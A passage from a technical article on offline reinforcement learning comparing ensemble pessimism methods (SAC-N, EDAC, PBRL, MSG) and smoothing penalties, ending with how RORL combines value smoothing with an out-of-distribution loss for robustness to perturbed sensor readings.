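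As evidence, they plotted the lowest similarity between any two gradients on hopper-medium against the policy's return, for various N. Runs with less aligned gradients did better. This is weak evidence on its own, because a larger N gives more pairs, which tends to lower the minimum whatever the reason larger ensembles do better. A direct intervention is much more convincing. With 50 networks, the policy scored 7.3 on hopper-medium and 2.3 on hopper-expert without a term to separate the gradients, and 101.6 and 110.1 with one.

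### EDAC's diversity term

That term is what distinguishes EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic) from SAC-N. Ideally it would raise the variance in whichever direction has the least, which is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Var(g). Computing that eigenvalue inside the training loop is expensive, so An and colleagues raise the sum of all the eigenvalues, the total variance. Because each gradient has length one, the total has a simple form, with ḡ for the average gradient:

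$$\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(g)=\frac1N\sum_j\|g_j\|^2-\|\bar g\|^2=1-\|\bar g\|^2$$

Maximising the total variance therefore means making the average gradient as short as possible. Expanding its squared length gives

$$\|\bar g\|^2=\frac1N+\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\langle g_i,g_j\rangle$$

The first part is constant and the second is a sum of cosine similarities between pairs. EDAC adds such a sum to the usual squared error, with a weight η:

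$$\min_{Q_1,\dots,Q_N}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\sum_{i}\big(Q_i(s,a)-y\big)^2+\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\langle g_i,g_j\rangle\right]$$

The target *y* and the policy's objective are the same as in SAC-N, and setting η to zero gives SAC-N back.

The total can be large even when the smallest eigenvalue is zero. If half the gradients pointed towards increasing one torque and half towards decreasing it, their average would be zero and the diversity term would be at its minimum, yet changes to the other two torques would carry no penalty. An and colleagues argue that minimising the similarities spreads the gradients uniformly in all directions, but this two-way split minimises them too. Random starting weights make such a neat split unlikely, and the hopper scores suggest that it isn't a practical problem.

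A more obvious way to make the Q-functions disagree is to reward them for giving different values. An and colleagues tried this on walker2d-expert. With a weak reward the values overflowed, and with a stronger one they fell far below zero. The best of three settings earned a return of 511, against 5,236 for EDAC. Rewarding different values also drives the Q-functions apart at recorded actions, where they should agree. In EDAC the standard deviation of their values was 1.2 at recorded actions and 10.5 at random ones. With the strongest reward for different values, it was 10.6 and 15.1.

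Too much diversity keeps the policy too close to the data, because a short average gradient makes the ensemble minimum fall quickly as the policy moves away from a recorded action. This is fine for expert data but bad when the recorded behaviour was poor. On hopper-random, the score fell from 25.3 with η = 0 to 6.7 with η = 1 and 1.9 with η = 5. The published EDAC results for hopper-random and halfcheetah-random use η = 0, so they are SAC-N results, with 50 networks for hopper-random and 10 for halfcheetah-random.

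### What the first tests found

An and colleagues trained each method for three million steps on 18 datasets and averaged the results over four random seeds. The datasets cover the five types already described plus *full-replay*, which contains everything an agent experienced while training up to expert level. The times and memory use below are for hopper-medium on one graphics card.

| Method | Average, 18 datasets | hopper-medium | Seconds per 1,000 steps | Memory (GB) |
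|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, two networks | 16.2 | 0.8 | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| CQL | 73.7 | 61.9 | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N (500 on hopper-medium) | 84.5 | 100.3 | 44.1 | 5.1 |
| EDAC (50 on hopper-medium) | 85.2 | 101.6 | 30.8 | 1.8 |

The jump from 16.2 to 84.5 comes entirely from adding Q-functions. EDAC's further gain of 0.7 is small and uneven, as it led SAC-N by 8.4 points on walker2d-medium-replay but trailed by 6.0 on hopper-random. Its main advantage on these tasks is that it needs fewer networks. In a separate sweep, it matched its reported hopper scores with fewer than 50. Using 500 networks only doubled SAC's training time, because a graphics card can run them in parallel, but it took nearly four times the memory.

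Diversity mattered more when data were scarce. On a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, with only 5,000 transitions from human demonstrations, SAC-N scored 9.5 and EDAC scored 52.1.

On the medium datasets, SAC-N and EDAC chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did, which is consistent with the idea that an untried action is acceptable when the Q-functions give it similar values. Adding Q-functions doesn't help every method, however. When An and colleagues gave CQL 100 Q-functions instead of two, its score on hopper-medium fell from 61.9 to 43.7, presumably because it then applied two penalties for the same uncertainty.

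### PBRL subtracts the disagreement directly

In SAC-N the strength of the penalty depends on how many networks there are. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made it an adjustable number instead. Their method, PBRL, trains ten Q-functions and uses their standard deviation U(*s*, *a*) as the measure of uncertainty. (Bai is also an author of the RORL paper.)

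PBRL lowers values in two places. For recorded transitions, the *k*-th Q-function moves towards its own target, with a share of the ensemble's disagreement taken off:

$$r+\gamma\left[Q'_k(s',a')-\beta_{\text{in}}\,U'(s',a')\right]$$

Bai and colleagues found that this alone did not control the values of untried actions. So at each recorded state they also sample ten actions from the current policy. No reward or next state exists for these actions, which rules out an ordinary target. PBRL makes one up by taking the Q-function's present estimate and lowering it:

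$$\max\left\{0,\;Q_k(s,a)-\beta_{\text{ood}}\,U(s,a)\right\},\qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)$$

Training holds this target fixed during each update and moves Q_k towards it. With β_ood at 5, an action whose estimates have a standard deviation of 10 gets a target 50 points below its current value. With β_ood at 0.2, the target is 2 points below. PBRL starts β_ood at 5, when all the estimates are poor, and decays it towards 0.2. If the sampled action is close to the data, U is small and the target is only slightly below the current value. The policy then maximises the minimum of the ten Q-functions, as in SAC-N.

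β_in is only 0.01, far smaller than the other weight and than the 1.56 that a minimum over ten networks implies, so nearly all of PBRL's pessimism comes from the sampled actions. Bai and colleagues tried replacing the sampling with other forms of regularisation, but none worked well, including spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply a network's output can change. Setting the made-up target to zero for every sampled action was too pessimistic and also lowered the values of recorded actions.

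PBRL averaged 74.4 on 15 datasets, compared with 67.4 for CQL. A version of PBRL that adds a fixed random network to each Q-function to keep the ensemble diverse averaged 76.7. An and colleagues' scores on the same datasets average 82.5 for SAC-N and 82.9 for EDAC. The gap probably overstates the difference between the methods, because An and colleagues trained for three times as long and tuned the number of networks and η, whereas PBRL used one configuration throughout. Even with only ten networks, PBRL was slower than CQL, taking 52.1 seconds per 1,000 steps against 30.3.

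### Every penalty concerns actions

SAC-N, EDAC and PBRL penalise uncertainty differently, but they all take their states from the dataset. SAC-N and EDAC evaluate their Q-functions at recorded states, with actions from the data or the policy. EDAC takes gradients with respect to the action and holds the state fixed. PBRL also trains on unfamiliar actions, but only at states from the dataset. When Bai and colleagues tested PBRL's uncertainty measure on walker2d, they added small and large amounts of noise to recorded actions and left the states unchanged. Disagreement within the ensemble rose with the noise.

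PBRL's theory calls for synthetic samples that vary in every direction, which random states paired with random actions would supply. But random states are harder to generate, and sampling only actions gave reasonable scores. Leaving out random states is sensible when all the state observations are accurate.

The ensemble methods have the same gap as CQL because none of their losses compares Q(*s*, *a*) with Q(*ŝ*, *a*) at a perturbed state *ŝ*, or the policy's actions at *s* with its actions at *ŝ*.

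The Q-functions may well disagree more at *ŝ*, but a deployed walker can't use that disagreement as a warning because only the policy network runs after training. That network produces the torques at *ŝ* by extrapolating from recorded states. It isn't clear from the equations whether ensemble pessimism makes this extrapolation steeper or gentler. EDAC keeps the policy close to recorded actions, which should help where neighbouring states in the data have similar actions and hurt where they don't. Yang and colleagues tested this by attacking ten-network versions of both SAC-N and EDAC.

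### Should the networks share a target?

SAC-N trains all its Q-functions towards one shared, pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this is a mistake because it can turn a penalty into a bonus. A network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so lowering its value at one state-action pair also shifts its values at others, sometimes upwards. Training then carries these shifts back from the values of later steps to those of earlier ones.

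They proved this for infinitely wide networks, with the mean minus one standard deviation as the pessimistic estimate. Suppose the penalty at some state-action pair depends on two later pairs with weights 1 and −0.5, and the standard deviations there are 1 and 3. With a shared target, the penalty is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, and subtracting it raises the estimate by 0.5. If each network has its own target, it first combines its own errors with those weights. The penalty is then the standard deviation of the results across the networks, which can't be negative.

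Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that this can happen by simulating 1,000 small random problems with linear Q-functions, 221 of which had a bonus somewhere. Each problem had only 25 transitions for 60 input dimensions, so the figure doesn't indicate how often the fault occurs with a million transitions.

Their own method, MSG, gives every Q-function a separate target and applies pessimism only when it updates the policy, by subtracting four or eight standard deviations. The benefit was large in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and gets a reward only near the goal. With 64 networks, MSG scored 72.6 on one of the large mazes, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier method. Versions with shared targets differed from MSG by only two lines of code, but they failed completely on the harder mazes.

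The case is much weaker on the walking robots. With four networks, a shared minimum did as well as MSG. With 64, the shared minimum got significantly worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG stayed the same. In An and colleagues' tests, however, scores improved as they added networks with a shared minimum. One possible reason for the difference is that MSG's training also includes a CQL-style penalty on many tasks, and adding networks to CQL hurt in An and colleagues' tests too. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that penalty useful on hopper and walker2d in particular. SAC-N and EDAC evidently score well on these robots despite the theoretical fault. PBRL has the fault only in part, because each of its Q-functions keeps its own value in the target but they all subtract a common penalty.

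### Replacing the ensemble

More recent work tries to get the same information about uncertainty with less computation, or to use it more precisely. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SAC-N takes the minimum separately for each action. For example, if one Q-function gives two actions values of 10 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 10, SAC-N gives both actions a value of 2, although neither Q-function gives both actions a value that low. A policy that picked each action half the time would be worth 6 under either Q-function, but SAC-N gives it a value of 2, the same as always picking one action.

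Their method, ERSAC, replaces this "box" of separate minimums with a set of plausible value combinations, such as an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the ensemble's estimates. It then uses the combination in that set that is worst for the policy as a whole. One version uses an *epinet* instead of an ensemble. An epinet is a single network with an extra random input that makes its estimates vary where data are sparse.

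The gains were largest with little data. In LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, SAC-N scored 69 from 1,000 transitions and the ellipsoid methods scored 97. From 100,000 transitions, SAC-N scored 98 and the ellipsoid methods 104 to 107. The fastest epinet version took 0.10 seconds per training epoch, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N. All these tests had a short list of possible actions, and the method uses a vector of values with one entry per action, so extending it to continuous torques would take further work. The "robustness" in its name refers to uncertain values, and Chenreddy and Delage did not test wrong readings.

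*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a PBRL-style penalty on disagreement and aims to use fewer computational resources than a plain ensemble. There is some reason for caution about such savings, because Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three ways of sharing parameters among ensemble members, and all three failed for most settings in AntMaze.

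*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses disagreement about the value of a *state* to decide how pessimistic to be there. It scales the disagreement by the typical prediction error on held-out data, which makes the values roughly comparable across tasks. This addresses unfamiliar states more directly, but UNIQ still trains on recorded states and has no term that compares neighbouring ones. Its headline scores also call for caution, because it reports an average of 101.6 over three seeds on hopper-medium-replay, while an ablation gives 59.3 for one of those seeds. Unless the ablation used a different training setup, the other two seeds would have to average about 123, and no method in its comparison exceeds 112 on any hopper dataset.

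### Where SAC-N and EDAC stand now

The same paper gathers published scores, which don't depend on UNIQ's own runs, for older methods on nine D4RL datasets (medium, medium-replay and medium-expert for each robot). EDAC has the highest average.

| Method | Average, nine datasets | hopper-medium |
|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 92.9 | 101.7 |
| ReBRAC | 89.7 | 102.3 |
| SAC-N | 83.5 | 40.8 |
| IQL | 81.6 | 67.5 |
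| CQL | 78.3 | 59.1 |

ReBRAC and IQL are later methods that don't rely on large ensembles for their pessimism. SAC-N's average is much lower here than the 92.7 it reached on the same nine datasets in the original tests, mostly because of hopper-medium. With the 100.3 that An and colleagues reported on that dataset, its average here would be 90.1. The number of networks, N, also matters most on Hopper, so a SAC-N score is hard to interpret unless N is reported with it. EDAC's average barely changed, from 93.5 to 92.9.

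SAC-N is still used in practice, for example to control fluid flows in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026). EDAC leads this table but may not be the best method available. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) present two newer algorithms, TD3-AWR and MoBRAC, that substantially outperform established baselines. They also object that earlier offline methods often relied on extensive, undocumented trials in the simulator to choose their settings. An and colleagues did publish the ranges they searched, but someone with only a log of past behaviour would have no simulator to find out that one robot needs ten networks and another needs 500.

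## Smooth policies and value functions, and the overestimation smoothing can cause

CQL and the ensemble methods never compare a recorded state with nearby states, so a natural fix is to add a penalty that does. Researchers first developed such penalties for agents that learn online, where they worked well. In offline learning, the penalties can make the agent overvalue states and actions it has no data on.

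### Smooth near the data, or smooth everywhere

A policy is *smooth* in the state if a small change in the reading changes its action distribution only a little. A Q-function is smooth in the state if the same change barely alters the value of any fixed action. The standard measure is the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number L for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If a torque depends on one reading with L = 2, an error of 0.1 in the reading can change the torque by at most 0.2.

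A *global* bound covers all pairs of states, including ones the agent will never meet. Spectral normalisation, which Bai and colleagues tried in PBRL, enforces such a bound by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, as *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes. That value is the most the matrix can stretch any input, so after the division the matrix can't increase the distance between two inputs. If the activation functions don't increase it either, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

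A Q-function with a tight global bound on how sharply it can change can't represent a large drop in value between similar states. A walker's value, for example, may fall by hundreds of points between a lean it can recover from and a slightly larger one it can't. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) says that such a strong constraint is unnecessary for value functions and can reduce their expressiveness.

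*Local* smoothness limits how sharply the policy or value function can change within a small neighbourhood, and this limit, the local Lipschitz constant, can vary between neighbourhoods. *L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) argues that the constant should be small in most places but large wherever a slight change of state should cause a large change in the policy or value. Nobody can set these constants by hand for every state, and computing a neural network's true constant is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Practical methods therefore pick neighbours of the states in the agent's experience and penalise differences in the function's output between them. This discourages steep changes near those states but does not guarantee smoothness around any particular one.

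### The SR²L penalties

RORL's smoothing terms descend from SR²L (Smooth Regularized Reinforcement Learning), which Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, designed for online agents. The policy penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi}}\left[\max_{\hat{s}\in B_\epsilon(s)}D_J\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big)\right]$$

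where ρ^π is the distribution of states the policy visits. The quantity inside the brackets is the objective of the action-difference attack, so training amounts to attacking the policy and then repairing it:

1. Take a visited state *s* and start from a random point near it.
2. Take ten gradient steps of size 0.2ε that increase the difference between the two action distributions, moving the point back into the box whenever it leaves.
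3. Hold the resulting ŝ fixed, and update the policy to earn more reward while reducing the difference, which has a weight λ.

For a Gaussian policy with the same noise σ in every state, the penalty is proportional to the squared change in the mean action divided by σ². Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the policy noisier instead of smoother, although extra noise usually reduces reward. For a policy without noise, Shen and colleagues use the squared change in the action.

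The penalty for the Q-function compares the values of the same action at the two states:

$$\mathcal{R}^{Q}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\max_{\hat{s}\in B_\epsilon(s)}\big(Q(s,a)-Q(\hat{s},a)\big)^2\right]$$

Here *D* is the agent's store of past transitions. Even with a smooth Q-function, the policy can switch abruptly where two actions are almost equally good, so smoothing the Q-function does not guarantee the smoother policy that Shen and colleagues expected. It does limit how much value the switch can lose. Suppose that moving from *s* to ŝ changes the value of every action by at most κ. The action that looks best at ŝ can then be worth at most 2κ less at *s* than the best action there, because at ŝ its own value may be κ too high and the other's κ too low. In the earlier example of the firm and gentle pushes, misreading the state reversed the choice of torque but lost only one point.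 Such losses can add up when an attacker falsifies every reading, and the penalty applies only to actions in the store.

Shen and colleagues added these penalties to two standard online algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, and trained ten policies per setting for 500,000 steps each. With TRPO, the smoothed policies earned a higher average reward on all four simulated robots (Swimmer, Halfcheetah, Hopper and Ant), and results varied less between runs. Results with DDPG were similar, whichever of its two networks they smoothed. None of these tests included any disturbance. They suggest that the gains arise because smoothness shrinks the set of policies the algorithm has to search, and because smooth control suits the physics of these robots.

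The experiments also perturbed the observed states in Swimmer and HalfCheetah, both randomly and adversarially, and the smoothed policies lost reward more slowly as the perturbations grew. The adversarial test favored these policies because it searched for the largest change in the action, which the policy penalty trains the agent to resist, and used the same kind of ten-step search as the penalty. None of the attacks was designed to lower the policy's value.

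### Past the edge of the data

Suppose a robot is on a ledge and its state is a single number, its position *s*. The data cover positions up to *s* = 1, where the ledge ends and the value is 90. At *s* = 1.1 the robot has slipped off and the true value is 10. The smoothing radius is 0.1, and Q(1) and Q(1.1) are the values of some fixed action at the two positions.

An agent learning online sometimes slips, so its experience includes *s* = 1.1 with a training target near 10. If the two positions come up equally often, training minimises

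$$\big(Q(1)-90\big)^2+\big(Q(1.1)-10\big)^2+\lambda\big(Q(1)-Q(1.1)\big)^2$$

The solution shrinks the gap between the two estimates from 80 to 80/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0.1, the estimates are 83.3 and 16.7, which still differ enough for the agent to detect the edge.

Offline, no transition starts at 1.1, so the middle term disappears. The other two are smallest when both estimates equal 90, and this is true for any positive λ. Turning the penalty down does not help in this idealised case because nothing pulls the other way. (In a real network, values elsewhere also influence the estimate at 1.1, so a weak penalty may not take it all the way to 90.)

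Offline training targets use only recorded next states, so the inflated value at 1.1 never enters a target directly. The penalty still draws the policy over the edge, because it also smooths the values of actions that lead there. Suppose the data contain a forward step from 0.9 to 1 with a reward of 2, which at γ = 0.99 has a value of 2 + 0.99 × 90 = 91.1. At *s* = 1 the data contain only standing still, which is worth 90. The smoothing penalty pulls the value of stepping forward at 1 up towards the 91.1 it has at 0.9. The policy then steps forward at *s* = 1, although the true value of doing so is 2 + 0.99 × 10 = 11.9.

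Ordinary pessimism offers some protection here. Stepping forward at *s* = 1 is an untried action at a recorded state, so CQL or PBRL would lower its value once the policy favoured it. The outcome depends on whether the pessimism term or the smoothing term is stronger.

Smoothing can also weaken the pessimism of ensemble methods by reducing the disagreement between their Q-functions. Suppose that without smoothing, ten Q-functions have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20 at *s* = 1.1. Their minimum is then about 40 − 1.56 × 20 = 9, which is close to the true value. Smoothing pulls each Q-function's value at 1.1 towards its value at *s* = 1, where all ten are roughly 90. If the mean at 1.1 rises to about 90 and the standard deviation falls to 1, the minimum becomes about 88, far above the true value.

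Yang and colleagues warn in general terms that smoothing can inflate values at the boundary of the data and lead the agent into unsafe areas. This is why they made RORL pessimistic about perturbed states.

As with the leaning torso, 90 is the right value at 1.1 if the change comes only from sensor error. Smoothing in effect treats the change as sensor error, which is a mistake when the robot has really slipped.

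### An obstacle dead ahead

Smoothing can also fail where there is plenty of data. For example, a car approaching an obstacle might need to steer at least 0.5 in either direction to get past, on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). If *x* is the car's sideways position relative to the obstacle's centre, the best policy steers left when *x* is negative and right when it is positive, so it switches direction at zero.

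Now suppose smoothing limits the change in steering to 0.2 for every 0.1 of *x*. Going from full left to full right then takes one unit of *x*. If the transition is centred on the obstacle, the car steers by 2*x*. It goes straight ahead at *x* = 0 and steers too little to clear the obstacle anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25, so it crashes there even when its readings are perfectly accurate.

Pessimism about values doesn't fix this. Even if the Q-function is exactly right and gives "straight ahead" a terrible value, the policy penalty still pushes the policy towards it because it is the midpoint between two good actions. The sharp policy is also vulnerable to attack. When the car is within ε of the centre, an attacker could report it on alternate sides at successive steps, so that it swerves left and right and ends up going forward. To avoid this, the policy would need memory so that it could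 choose a side and stick to it.

A stochastic policy could in principle be smooth without aiming at the obstacle, by gradually changing the probability of a full left turn from 1 to 0. The Gaussian policies common in this field have a single peak, so they can only move that peak through the middle. With a finite set of actions, a deterministic policy cannot change its action gradually, and *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that if such a policy is continuous on a connected state space, it must choose the same action everywhere.

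Tang and Hauser (2018), in *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts*, found the same failure without any smoothing penalty. They trained networks to predict optimal paths, including a drone's path around a sphere. As the drone's starting point moved up or down, the optimal path switched between going over the sphere and under it. Near this switch, a standard network predicted a path that cut into the sphere.

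In a simpler task, swinging a pendulum upright, the standard network succeeded in 717 of 1,000 trials, while a classifier that picked one of three specialised networks succeeded in 998. When Tang and Hauser then trained the classifier and the three networks together, the prediction error fell slightly, from 0.030 to 0.028, but successes dropped to 896. The error measure does not detect the failures caused by averaging two good paths.

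A smoothing penalty is not a hard limit, so how much this matters depends on the penalty's weight, λ. Suppose 1% of the training states lie within ε of the flip. A full switch from −1 to 1 has a squared difference of 4, so keeping the flip adds only 0.04λ to the average loss, and the policy will keep it if crashing would add more. Kobayashi relies on this trade-off when using one weight for all states. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the usual loss of performance comes from directly constraining actions in many state directions, not from smoothness itself.

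### Smoothing by data augmentation

One offline method smooths the Q-function without an explicit penalty. Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg (2021), in *S4RL*, make slightly altered copies of each recorded state and train on the average value over the copies. With *k* copies, written s̃ᵢ, the Q-function minimises the squared difference between

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}Q(\tilde{s}_i,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r+\gamma\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}Q(\tilde{s}'_i,a')$$

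When Q is averaged over two randomly perturbed copies of a state, each update only requires the average to match the target, so values of 80 and 100 would satisfy a target of 90. But training draws new copies for each update, so uneven values produce errors on other draws. If the copies are independent and the target is fixed, the expected squared error includes half the variance of Q across copies, which acts as an implicit smoothing penalty.

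S4RL assumes that the reward barely changes when the state is altered. This assumption would fail on the ledge, because a copy of *s* = 1 placed at 1.1 keeps the target of 90. Sinha and colleagues recognise that the choice of alteration matters more offline, since only an online agent can visit a badly chosen state and correct its value.

They tried seven alterations on top of CQL, on 12 walking-robot datasets and without attacking the readings:

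| Alteration of the state | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| None (plain CQL) | 50.0 |
| Small shift chosen from the Q-function's gradient | 61.6 |
| Gaussian noise | about 61 |
| Uniform noise | 59.7 |
| Blend with the next recorded state | 56.7 |
| Random rescaling | 51.6 |
| Swapping two readings | 47.7 |
| Setting one reading to zero | 45.3 |

Deleting or swapping readings probably hurt performance because it removed information the Q-function needs, such as a joint's velocity. The gains from noise are large, but Sinha and colleagues took the plain CQL scores from the original benchmark paper instead of running CQL themselves, so differences in implementation may account for some of the gains. The gradient-based version also beat CQL on robot-arm tasks, with success rates of 88% and 54%, for example, at reaching around a wall.

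None of these results concerns false readings. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.0003. S4RL also updates the policy on unaltered states, so any smoothness in the policy can only come through the Q-function.

### Adding smoothing to existing offline methods

The RORL paper includes four experiments that test smoothing under attack without RORL's extra pessimism about perturbed states. Yang and colleagues added smoothing penalties to an existing method in three of them and S4RL's augmentation to PBRL in the fourth. IQL (implicit Q-learning) learns its values without evaluating untried actions.

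| Method | Addition | Medium datasets | Largest radius | Effect under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | smoothing | walker2d | 0.15 | clear gain, especially at larger radii |
| IQL | smoothing | all three robots | 0.3 | slight gain on walker2d and hopper, little on halfcheetah |
| EDAC | smoothing | walker2d | 0.3 | slight gain at radii of 0.2 to 0.3, significantly worse overall |
| PBRL | S4RL | walker2d, halfcheetah | 0.3 | slight gain on walker2d, little on halfcheetah |

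CQL and EDAC gave opposite results on the same dataset, so the choice of robot and data can't explain the difference. CQL's gain is also unlikely to be an artefact of one attack, since it appeared both under an attack that maximised the change in behaviour and under one that minimised the estimated value. Smoothing can evidently help a method that is pessimistic only about actions, but it may not help every offline method.

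Yang and colleagues conclude from the EDAC and IQL results that smoothing must be paired with explicit pessimism about perturbed states. The ledge example shows why that could be true, and the ensemble calculation suggests why smoothing might hurt EDAC in particular. But the experiments don't establish the cause, because none of them compares the estimated values at perturbed states with the returns an agent would get from there. Yang and colleagues had a simulator, so they could have placed the robot in those states and measured the returns.

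The smoothing weights are another possible explanation. The IQL test used the weights chosen for RORL, and the EDAC test kept most of them. In RORL, the penalty on the Q-function has a weight of 0.0001 relative to the ordinary squared error, whereas the policy penalty has a weight of 0.1 or more. The two penalties measure different things, so their weights aren't directly comparable. But with such a small weight on the Q-function penalty, much of the effect may have come from the policy penalty, and EDAC may have lost performance because its policy was too smooth, as with the car. Yang and colleagues added both penalties to EDAC together, so we can't tell from the result which one caused the loss. EDAC might also have done better with weights chosen for it.

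A further IQL experiment, on AntMaze with no attack on the readings, smoothed the Q-function with weights of 0.01 or 0.1, at least 100 times larger than before. Smoothing raised the score on four of six datasets, and the average rose from 63.0 to 64.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps value spread outwards from the goal when rewards are rare. A one-point gain over three seeds is small, and the score on one of the large mazes fell by 7.5 points, but scores did not collapse generally, as they would under severe overestimation. Mazes may not test for overestimation well, however, because inflated values for positions inside walls do little harm when the robot can't reach them.

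The PBRL result is the least informative about overestimation. S4RL barely constrains the policy's behaviour at perturbed states, and if Yang and colleagues kept its original noise level, the training perturbations were about a thousandth of the largest attack radius. One would expect such training to have little effect whether or not the values at the edge of the data were too high.

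## How RORL combines smoothing with pessimism

RORL starts from SAC-10, which is SAC-N with ten Q-functions, and adds three terms to its training. Two are smoothing penalties modelled on SR²L, one for the policy and one for the Q-functions. The third, the *OOD loss*, lowers value estimates at perturbed states and has no counterpart in SR²L, which is an online method.

### One training step

Yang and colleagues give the algorithm as a loop that repeats until training converges. With their settings for the walking robots, one pass goes like this:

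1. Draw 256 recorded transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*).
2. Around each recorded state, draw 10 or 20 perturbed states *ŝ* from a small box, and measure how much the value of the recorded action *a* changes inside it.
3. At each perturbed state, sample an action *â* from the current policy, and measure how much the ten Q-functions disagree about it.
4. Update every Q-function on the weighted sum of three losses.
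5. Update the policy, with a penalty on how much its action distribution changes inside the box.

The Q-functions therefore train on three kinds of state-action pair, each with its own loss.

| Pair | State | Action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*s*, *a*) | recorded | recorded | squared error against the SAC-N target |
| (*ŝ*, *a*) | perturbed | recorded | value smoothing |
| (*ŝ*, *â*) | perturbed | the policy's choice at *ŝ* | OOD loss |

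For each Q-function Q_i the sum is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(y-Q_i(s,a)\big)^2+\beta_Q\,L_{\text{smooth}}(s,a)+\beta_{\text{ood}}\,L_{\text{ood}}(s)\Big]$$

The target *y* is the same as in SAC-N, so it uses the recorded reward and next state and no perturbed states. The other two losses have no reward or next state, so they use the Q-functions' current estimates instead.

### A rise costs four times as much as a fall

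SR²L penalises the squared difference between Q(*s*, *a*) and Q(*ŝ*, *a*), whichever is larger. RORL treats the two directions differently. Write δ = Q_i(*ŝ*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, *a*), with δ₊ for its positive part and δ₋ for its negative part. The value-smoothing loss is

$$L_{\text{smooth}}(s,a)=\max_{\hat{s}\in B_\epsilon(s)}\Big[(1-\tau)\,\delta_+^2+\tau\,\delta_-^2\Big]$$

Yang and colleagues set τ to 0.2 in all their tasks. If the estimate rises by 4 between *s* and *ŝ*, the loss is 0.8 × 16 = 12.8. If it falls by 4, the loss is 0.2 × 16 = 3.2. The reasoning is that an overestimate can lead an offline policy to choose a bad action, while an underestimate does little harm. A fall has to be twice as large as a rise to produce the same loss, so the maximum more often selects perturbed states whose values look too high, and training concentrates on them.

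Training can reduce the smoothing loss on a rise either by lowering Q(*ŝ*, *a*) or by raising Q(*s*, *a*). Setting τ to zero removes the penalty on falls, so the smoothing loss never pushes Q(*s*, *a*) back down. This probably explains why Yang and colleagues found that a very small τ can cause overestimation at recorded pairs. On walker2d-medium, τ = 0 and τ = 0.5 both performed worse than τ = 0.2.

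The asymmetry makes the ledge problem milder but doesn't solve it. In that example, the value at the edge, *s* = 1, was 90, and the true value just past it, at 1.1, was 10. If a Q-function estimates the value at 1.1 as 40, the drop of 50 still adds 0.2 × 2,500 = 500 to the smoothing loss, which is still lowest when both estimates are 90. Keeping the estimate at 1.1 low requires a separate mechanism that pushes it down.

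### A steady downward push at perturbed states

The OOD loss supplies that force. It uses all the perturbed states drawn around *s*, not only the worst, and samples one action *â* from the policy at each:

$$L_{\text{ood}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}\in B_\epsilon(s),\;\hat{a}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})}\Big[\big(\underbrace{Q_i(\hat{s},\hat{a})-\lambda\,u(\hat{s},\hat{a})}_{\text{target, held constant}}-Q_i(\hat{s},\hat{a})\big)^2\Big]$$

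Here *u* is the standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates, and λ sets how much of it to subtract. PBRL lowers the values of the policy's actions in almost the same way, but only at recorded states. PBRL also stops its targets from going below zero, while RORL's formula has no such floor.

If four Q-functions value a pair (*ŝ*, *â*) at 48, 50, 52 and 54, their mean is 51 and their standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. With λ = 1, each Q-function's target is about 2.24 below its own estimate, so the targets are about 45.8, 47.8, 49.8 and 51.8.

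Q_i appears twice in the loss and cancels, leaving λ²u², which is 5 in this example. The loss still pushes Q_i down because the target is *detached*, meaning that training treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to each estimate is then 2λu, or 4.47, so every Q-function gets the same downward push. Training then computes new targets from the new estimates. If all four have dropped by one point, to 47, 49, 51 and 53, the standard deviation is still 2.24 and the push is as strong as before. If the estimates had been 50.5, 50.8, 51.2 and 51.5, the standard deviation would be 0.38 and the push about a sixth as strong.

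Without detachment, training would minimise the disagreement itself. It would pull 48 up and 54 down towards the mean of 51 without changing the mean, and would gradually erase the uncertainty measure the method depends on.

The OOD loss keeps lowering the value estimate at (*ŝ*, *â*) until the Q-functions agree or something else counteracts it, which is mostly the ordinary training targets. When (*ŝ*, *â*) is nearly the same as (*s*, *a*), the network can hardly lower its estimate at the first pair without also lowering it at the second, where the recorded reward holds the estimate in place. When the policy's action differs a lot from the recorded one, this constraint is weaker and the value can fall further.

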